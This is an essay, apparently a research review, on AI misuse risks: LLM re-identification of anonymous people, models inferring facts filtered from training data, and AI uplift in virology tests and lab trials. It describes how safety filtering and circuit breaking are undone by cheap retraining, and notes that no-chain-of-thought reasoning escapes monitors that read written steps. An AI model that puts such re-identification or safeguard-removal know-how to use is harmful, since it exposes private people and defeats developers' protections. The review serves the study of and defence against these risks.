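Netflix released a large set of customers' film ratings without their names, and in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to match such ratings to people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated this with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, both since replaced by newer models. Each model received a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the star scores and dates changed, and had to find that customer among 1,000.

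Given eight films, both models and the older method, from 2008, identified the customer at least 97% of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of customers, against 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%, no better than the older method, and its results varied widely between runs. Ko and colleagues examined the failures and found that Claude often failed to narrow the candidates to one, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them. Strict elimination could not settle these cases, and GPT-5's advantage came from guessing better. The models could also write and run programs, so the test does not show how much they worked out unaided.

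Ko and colleagues also built InferLink, a test made of pairs of small tables about invented people. Each table has ten rows, and exactly one person appears in both but is unnamed in one of them. When the user asked an innocent question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more money, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 13%. When the user openly asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92% and 85%.

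The tables were the same each time, so GPT-5's 13% reflects its propensity, not a lack of ability. Testing only the innocent requests would have made it seem much less capable than it was. If an assistant unmasks a customer for an honest analyst, it has made a mistake, but a dishonest analyst could use the same innocent-looking request to identify someone on purpose.

Adding an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate on the innocent requests from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. This is encouraging for a company that runs its own assistant, but the instruction offers less protection against someone who controls what instructions the model gets.

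### Remembering, looking up and deducing

A model that names the right person may have recognised them rather than deduced who they are. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) addresses this with 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The researchers know who each interview is about, so they can check every answer. Of the 15 combinations of models and settings they tested, the best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

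Wen and Li then switched off web search for several models. Three of them, all open-weight, still identified 15% to 28% of the people, presumably from what they remembered from training. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased its accuracy from 38.9% to 48.1%, but it also increased the share of interviews in which the right name appeared in the search results, from 42.0% to 53.3%. Once the name had appeared, the models picked it out 91% of the time overall. The harder part was working out what to search for, which has more to do with induction and planning than with elimination.

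In another experiment, Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 34% on a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had previously solved. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions, attributed them to errors in the transcript, and kept the correct candidate, whom strict deduction would have ruled out.

Recognition can go much further when a model knows an author's style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. The reviews were unpublished, and the model had no web access or list of candidates. The Chinese technology journalist 一水 (2026) reports in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* that there were 3,342 reviewers and that other models scored between 5.4% and 48.8%.

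Iyyer found that accuracy depended both on how much of an author's writing was in the training data and on reasoning effort. This weakens an argument by Lermen and colleagues, who take the benefit of extra effort as evidence that memory alone cannot explain their results. If extra effort also helps a model recognise a familiar style, some of the benefit may come from better use of memory.

### How far the results carry over to real victims

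People who link their Hacker News account to their real name are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that these people's profiles, even after editing, are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the measured recall may be too high. A more realistic test uses 1,250 interviews that Anthropic conducted with professionals about AI and published after removing names. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that it had named nine correctly and two incorrectly. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 identifications, or 3.4%. This is far below the 67% recall on Hacker News, but it is a minimum, because there is no answer key and some correct matches may have been impossible to verify.

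Most of the experiments also assume that the person is somewhere among the candidates. In real life, a whistleblower may have no LinkedIn profile at all. Let $\pi$ be the share of anonymous profiles that do have a match, $r$ the recall, $w$ the rate of wrong names for people who have a match, and $f$ the rate at which the system names somebody when no match exists. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}.$$

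Suppose $r$ is 45% and $w$ and $f$ are both 0.45%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision is 50%, meaning half the identifications are wrong.

Lermen and colleagues tested this with 5,000 Reddit profiles that had no match. They report that their method would still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. That requires $f$, the share of profiles without a match that the method wrongly matches, to be no higher than about one in a million, and 5,000 profiles are too few to establish such a low rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method works when hardly anyone has a match, though its success in easier conditions is well supported.

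Potential victims and organisations that publish their words can also make identification harder. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an AI agent had verifiably identified the speaker. Automatically removing names and similar details still left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model. A more thorough method, in which a language model finds and rewrites revealing passages, left between zero and seven identifiable and kept roughly three-quarters of the information that researchers might want. This is a good defence for an organisation that is about to publish data, but it cannot protect posts that strangers have already copied.

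### A change in cost more than in ability

A skilled investigator would notice the same clues as Lermen and colleagues' system, but would take hours to follow them up. The researchers do not argue that the system detects things people cannot. Most anonymous people have been safe because nobody thought identifying them was worth the effort.

*AI 已经能开盒所有人*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), describes a more recent experiment by researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR in which AI matched professional private investigators at a cost of \$16, compared with nearly \$300 for the investigators. The researchers also had AI compile longer files on about 140 consenting volunteers. One volunteer found that the AI had revealed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden, by noticing that the dates of two relationships overlapped. If the dates were right, the overlap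 followed by deduction, and neither relationship would have been damaging to mention alone.

At those prices, \$3,000 pays for ten investigations by a person or about 190 by AI. As with finding software flaws, cheaper attempts let an attacker try many more targets. An uplift trial that measured only whether investigators succeed more often with AI might find no gain and miss most of the danger. A useful trial would need to measure how many people they can identify with a given amount of time and money.

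Companies that provide AI models could try to refuse requests to identify anonymous people, or detect attempts to do so. In his own summary, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen doubts that this will be enough, because summarising profiles and ranking candidates look like ordinary tasks, and nobody monitors a model that people run on their own computers. He thinks websites could do more in the short term by making it harder to download users' posts in bulk. That would reduce the risk without changing any model's ability to reason.

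### What a hazard test for deduction should contain

To measure deduction itself, testers should use invented people, so that models can't rely on memorized facts, and supply every clue and candidate needed for an answer. InferLink comes close, but finding the one person shared by two ten-row tables is easy, and a match always exists. A stronger test would include thousands of candidates, some of them nearly identical, and many profiles with no match, so that the right answer is often nobody. Testers should run the same model with different amounts of reasoning and report recall at a fixed, high precision. They should also ask for the answer explicitly, so that they don't mistake reluctance for inability.

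They still could not tell from that score how much danger real people face. They would need to test the complete system, with and without web search, on text from consenting volunteers, including some who had tried to stay anonymous. The results should include the cost of each correct name, the number of wrong names, and how well human investigators do with the same material. Repeating the test with innocent-looking requests, and again with rewritten text, would show how much the model's propensities and the victims' defences reduce the danger. No published study does all of this, though most parts of such a test already exist.

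Wen and Li want developers to test for re-identification before they release a model, but they don't say what score should require extra safeguards. The other studies don't either, and nobody else appears to have proposed a threshold for this harm. A threshold based on recall alone would be hard to defend, since the same system identified 3% of one group of film fans and 48% of another. A limit on correct names per \$1,000, at a stated precision and for a stated kind of profile, would better reflect what makes the ability harmful. But a model could cross that limit because web searches had become cheaper, even if its deductions hadn't improved.

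## Induction: working out facts that were removed from training data

A developer that does not want its model to learn how to make a weapon can leave that material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this kind of filtering works against some unwanted capabilities, but it is expensive, makes errors and can lower the quality of the data. Developers differ in what they filter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a recent model, removed sexual content and personal data but left filters for specific harms for later.

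A filter may remove every document that states a fact and still leave others that contain clues to it. Suppose someone tears the recipe for a secret sauce out of a cookbook. Other pages may still include a shopping list with its ingredients, a warning that it curdles if it boils, and uses for the leftovers. A good cook might work out the recipe from these. If a model can do the same across millions of documents, a developer can't be sure which facts it can provide just by checking what the filter removed.

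### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration, using harmless facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short statements about the distance between "City 50337" and a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. No statement identified City 50337, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it, so no nearby city could reveal the answer. Exact distances to two known cities usually leave two possible locations, and a third distance identifies the right one. The statements therefore identified the city as Paris only when combined.

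The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any of the statements or letting it write out its reasoning. It gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over five cities and ten trained copies. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, calls this out-of-context reasoning because the model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in its context window.

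Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks with the same general form. Each task has a hidden fact $z$. The training documents are sampled from a source $\varphi_T(z)$ that depends on $z$, and the test questions come from a different source, $\varphi_E(z)$. Because the questions look nothing like the documents, a model can answer them well only if it has learned $z$ itself.

| Task | What GPT-3.5 saw in training | What it had to infer | Result |
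|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single tosses | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a lean in the right direction |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | Each function's definition | Right for most of the simple ones, worse for complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions they were | Poor, though better than the baseline |
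| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, on average |

The coin task shows how many weak clues a model can combine. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Trained copies of GPT-3.5 often gave the wrong figure, but for 22 of 24 copies, the researchers could tell which coin the copy had seen from the probabilities it assigned.

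GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although OpenAI had not disclosed how the models differed, so size may not be the reason. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that a dangerous subject would require. Their training sets also made the inferences easier, since nearly every document contained a clue. In ordinary training data, the clues would be scattered among a vast number of irrelevant pages.

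In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could use facts from its training to explain something new. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model some replies, presented as its own, and asked for its name. It reliably recognised only Pangolin. Seeing replies in Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so it mostly failed at connecting the replies to the descriptions it had learned.

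Models have since improved at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2025) tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly and 34% of the three-step ones. Smaller models still struggle. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), no model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years.

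Reasoning without written steps matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading those steps. A criminal, however, would have no reason to limit how much the model writes. These results may therefore understate what a reasoning model could infer, provided that it can recall the scattered clues.

### Recognising a familiar idea or working out a new one

Treutlein and colleagues hid the name of Paris, but they never removed Paris from the model's knowledge. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference may matter. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning had often just added much the same set of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. On most of the tasks, training such a vector directly worked at least as well as ordinary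 fine-tuning. They suggest that the vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has. On this account, the model learned from the distances that "City 50337" was another name for a city it already knew, and a model that had never read about Paris would lack the concept the vector relies on.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. They made up eight nonsense words and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. They mixed sentences about these words into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One property appeared with only a single member of the tree. For that member's closest relative, the models came to treat this property as more probable than comparable properties of more distant members. This preference disappeared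 when the researchers left out the shared properties, so the models must have inferred the families from those properties.

This is closer to working out a missing fact, but the only evidence is a change in probabilities. The models did not state the fact and build on it. The effect also faded once the sentences stopped appearing in training. With the same amount of data, it was weaker in larger models, perhaps because they could memorise each sentence separately and had less need to generalise. More general training beforehand made it stronger. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a larger model will fill either more gaps or fewer.

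A model that fills gaps will also fill some of them wrongly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trace correct and false inferences in five language models to one mechanism, which associates ideas whether or not one causes the other. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, put the trade-off into a formula. Consider only the unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling, and let $\gamma$ be the average chance that one the model produces is true. Then

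$$\frac{\text{expected true statements}}{\text{expected false statements}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 20%, the model produces four wrong answers for every correct one. A person who relied on it for a missing fact would need a way to tell which answers were correct. That might mean testing each one in a laboratory and understanding why the wrong ones failed.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also show that models can reach real findings they never read. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer published after the models' knowledge cutoff. The models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. Training on such data from another science also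 helped, but only when combined with some data from the right field. This last result is mildly encouraging for a filter that removes a whole field, because it suggests that general scientific knowledge is a poor substitute for data from that field.

### How well filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested filtering by training models from scratch on general text, with and without material related to biological threats. The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A small language model then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. Both stages together added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document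 the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology to avoid dangerous questions. A model can beat chance on the original test without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

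These models had not worked out the missing facts from the clues that remained. This is the best direct evidence against the worry that models can do so, but the models were small by current standards and had not been trained to reason step by step. The filter was also deliberately too broad. It removed most of the related material along with the target facts, and many of the clues must have gone with it. This fits a finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer who wants to remove a single fact and keep everything around it has less reason to be confident that the model won't work it out.

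*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much a model can infer about a subject it was never trained on. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers trained some models on all kinds of proteins and others on a collection without viral proteins, then compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory results. They scored agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally.

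About a third of the benefit of scale therefore remained after filtering, though the margin of error is 13% to 60%. Some of it may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in the training data. Predicting the effects of mutations is also a general skill, and it doesn't show that the models could reconstruct any missing sequence. One family of viruses also accounted for most of the average loss in performance, and in the mutation test it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect.

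### Putting the missing text back

Someone who has the missing text does not need the model to infer it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data answered well when given the relevant summary, so they could still use the knowledge that filtering had removed. A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, and it stopped models from using the summaries. But every defence the team tried failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

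O'Brien and colleagues point out that supplying the model with a document may give an attacker little uplift, because anyone who can search for the document can also read it. This argument is weaker if the attacker needs the model to explain the document.

When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can retrain it. Earlier defences often failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run costs about \$50 for someone with the right data and skills. Restoring their own largest protein model cost at most about \$80. The cost rose with the size of the model, but it would have to rise enormously to stop a well-organised group.

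Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, out of the main training data. At intervals during training, they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. Restoring a billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

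Induction plays a fairly small role in misuse. A user can give the model any dangerous fact that is easy to find. If nobody has published the fact, a filter has nothing to remove, and inferring it would be a new discovery. A model's ability to infer removed facts matters most when those facts are hard to obtain but ordinary text contains many clues to them.

No known publication shows a model reconstructing real hazardous knowledge that had been filtered out of its training data. The demonstrations all use harmless stand-ins, such as cities, coins, invented chatbots and new materials. The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that models can't do this, because few researchers can train large models with and without a dangerous subject, and anyone who observed such a reconstruction would have good reason not to publish the details.

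### Rule-discovery games

Abstract tests of induction are often games. In one that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule. The player proposes other sets of three, learns whether each one fits, and tries to name the rule. Most players guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12. That set fits, and so does every similar one, because the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Only a set that breaks the player's own rule, such as 1, 2, 7, can show that the guess is too narrow.

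*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns this into a test for language models, using words because models have probably read about the original. A model might see the names of three vertebrates when the rule is simply "animals". It then has up to 20 turns to propose other sets and name the rule. Each of 12 models played 100 games. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, while no model without reasoning training exceeded 41%. Two small reasoning models scored only 12% and 21%, so reasoning training was not enough by itself. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the best current model would probably score above 75%.

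Success depended heavily on trying to disprove one's own guess. GPT-5.2-Chat used only 27% of its tests to look for confirmation, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 4.15 as the share of confirming tests goes from none to all. Cutting that share from 75% to 25% would therefore multiply the odds by

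$$e^{4.15 \times 0.5} \approx 8.$$

The games are designed to favor this strategy, because the first examples always suggest a rule that is too narrow. When a guess is too broad, a test that the player expects to succeed can also disprove it.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can act on a rule once they have found it. In their test, Hero's Journey, a model reads accounts of past adventures and must infer, for example, which weapon defeats which kind of guardian. It then has to buy the weapon, travel to the castle and fight. There are eight tasks, and the accounts always contain enough evidence to identify the rule. A model could also succeed by trying every option, so the score rewards speed. If trying everything would take $n$ attempts and the model succeeds on attempt $t$, its efficiency is

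$$\frac{n/t-1}{n-1}.$$

With nine options, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25, and on the ninth 0. The researchers multiply this score by the success rate.

People beat the best of six models by 13% on this measure and by 30% at stating the rule in words, though only seven people took part. Some models did fairly well without being able to state the rule, apparently by copying items from the accounts. Others inferred more than they could apply. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, did better when it only had to name the answer than when it had to carry out the steps, especially when the hidden rule concerned the steps themselves.

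A high score on such games is poor evidence that a model could infer facts filtered out of its training data. The games give the player all the clues, and *FALSIFYBENCH* also gives immediate feedback on every guess. A filtered model has to draw on clues scattered through its training data, and nobody confirms its guesses. Even a model that plays perfectly will fail if the filter has removed the clues. A low score is somewhat more reassuring, but a model that is bad at designing tests may still recognise a pattern in its training data.

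### A test that joins the two

To find out whether game scores predict anything about filtering, researchers would have to train several versions of the same model around a harmless fact. One version would see everything. The second would see everything except the documents that state the fact, and the third would also lose the documents that hint at it. If the three versions answer questions about the fact correctly with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the share of the lost knowledge that the model recovers by inference is

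$$\frac{b-c}{a-c}.$$

For example, results of 80%, 30% and 10% give a share of 20/70, or about 29%. The researchers could widen the filter in stages to see how many related documents a developer must remove before the share approaches zero. They should also count confident wrong answers, since a model that guesses freely will sometimes be right.

They would then repeat the experiment with models that score differently on the games, testing each model with and without written reasoning, and with and without a chance to check its guesses. If the models with higher scores consistently recovered more of the removed facts, developers could use the games as a cheap early warning. Otherwise, developers would have to test their data filters directly.

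The test fails if a model remembers the answer, and it is hard to disguise a familiar subject. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to disguise real languages by swapping letters within each alphabet. One model still recognised several languages from their accented letters, so the researchers had to replace those too. Researchers could instead train a model only on old texts and ask it about later discoveries, but later text can leak into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check for such leaks, because a model that can recall events after its cutoff date must have been trained on later text.

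Training many large models from scratch would be expensive, but researchers could instead mix invented facts into the later stages of training, as Sobotka and colleagues did. Because invented facts may leave tidier clues than real ones, a developer with secure facilities could run a final version of the test on a hazardous subject and publish only the share of facts the model recovered.

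## Diagnosing failed experiments: biology tests and laboratory trials

A person who has every fact about a biological procedure may still fail to carry it out, because laboratory work often goes wrong even when people follow the instructions. A failed experiment rarely shows what caused the failure. Laboratory scientists troubleshoot by reasoning back from the result to its most likely cause, which is a form of abduction. Researchers have given models a hard troubleshooting test and have also run trials with people, so we can check whether the test scores predict what people can do.

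### Why failures stop beginners

A recipe describes what happens when everything works, so it is little help to a baker whose loaf has come out flat. The yeast may be dead, the kitchen too cold or the dough too salty. An experienced baker looks at the loaf, remembers others like it and checks the likeliest cause first. A beginner has to go through the causes one by one. If $n$ causes are equally likely, finding the right one takes on average

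$$\frac{n+1}{2}$$

attempts. For an experiment that takes a week to repeat and has eight possible faults, that is four and a half weeks. Someone who can narrow the faults to two needs a week and a half.

Much of this skill is "tacit knowledge", know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers) says that misuse of biology has been rare partly because this knowledge is hard to acquire. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on that difficulty, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, beginners are already more dangerous than many people assume, and AI has less of a barrier to remove.

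### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure troubleshooting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322. SecureBio also excluded the most hazardous material, so the test measures skill with standard methods, which scientists use every day for good purposes.

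The questions are hard partly because of their format. In the multiple-choice version, a model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe. If someone judges each of $n$ statements correctly with probability $p$, and the judgements are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^n$. With five statements,

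$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22, \qquad 0.85^5 \approx 0.44.$$

A fairly small improvement on single statements can therefore double the score.

Those two scores are close to the actual results from 2025. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to their specialties. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the best score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

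It is unclear how much of this lead comes from reasoning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already outscored the median virologist in February 2024, before reasoning models existed, and SecureBio concludes that reasoning models did not create the lead. Its explanation is that the answer key records what several virologists agree on, and models have absorbed that consensus from a vast number of papers and forum posts. If that is right, the test measures knowledge at least as much as diagnosis. Reasoning training may have widened the lead, but comparing o3 with older models can't settle this because they differ in other ways too.

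Models have improved since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the best score is probably higher now. But a model that beats every expert can't rank any higher against them, and models' answers sometimes differ from the answer key in ways that made SecureBio wonder how to measure further progress.

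In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test that is closer to what a troubleshooter sees in ordinary laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Everyday data include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which usually don't appear in the figures of published papers. The test still evaluates the model without a person using it.

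### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial with people took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to two groups. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

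The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Three core tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

In the following table, a ratio above 1 favours the group with AI. The 95% interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

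| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

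Four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the group without AI, so two more successes with AI would have reversed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a trial of this size could have detected that difference. Because the actual rates were so much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval is therefore wide, running from a large disadvantage for the AI group to a success rate 2.6 times as high as the other group's.

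Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

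Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. This is partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, and partly because some people were better at the work. Participants with higher scores on a non-verbal reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully, while heavier use of AI made no clear difference. An average over volunteers may therefore understate what an unusually capable beginner could do.

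The low success rates surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the main result. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, although they know the work best. People with a record of accurate forecasts came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to help much more than it did.

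### Large gains at a desk

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Ten of their 57 novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task. Participants could use several models from mid-2025 and spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

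The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentages. Starting from an accuracy of about 5%,

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22} \approx 0.18.$$

Accuracy therefore rose from about 5% to almost 18%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%.

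The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone and assisted novices scored 25%. A criminal who wanted only written answers would have done better to copy the model's. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, on which assisted novices beat every model. But a few participants had found its questions posted in full online, so this result is poor evidence that the novices improved on the models' answers.

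AI did not help on one task, a long virology problem for which both groups received the main scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped. If so, finding knowledge accounts for a large part of the gain on other tasks. However, the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem. In their language-model analysis of participants' written answers, AI access was associated with more correction of major errors but not with more independent research. The evidence on whether knowledge or reasoning produced the gains is therefore mixed.

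### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran a much smaller laboratory trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three with AI and two without. Even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence that AI helped. If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time.

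Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which is when troubleshooting matters most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges that this may have made the task look easier than it was. The observations were more useful than the totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The team argues that uplift studies should record such failures in detail instead of concentrating on statistical significance, which small studies rarely reach. This is sensible for learning how AI helps or misleads people, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

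### Why the results differ

A correct answer from the model completes a desk task, but in laboratory work somebody still has to notice the problem, describe it, understand the advice and carry it out skillfully. The Virology Capabilities Test gives a model a well-written account of the problem and the relevant picture, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

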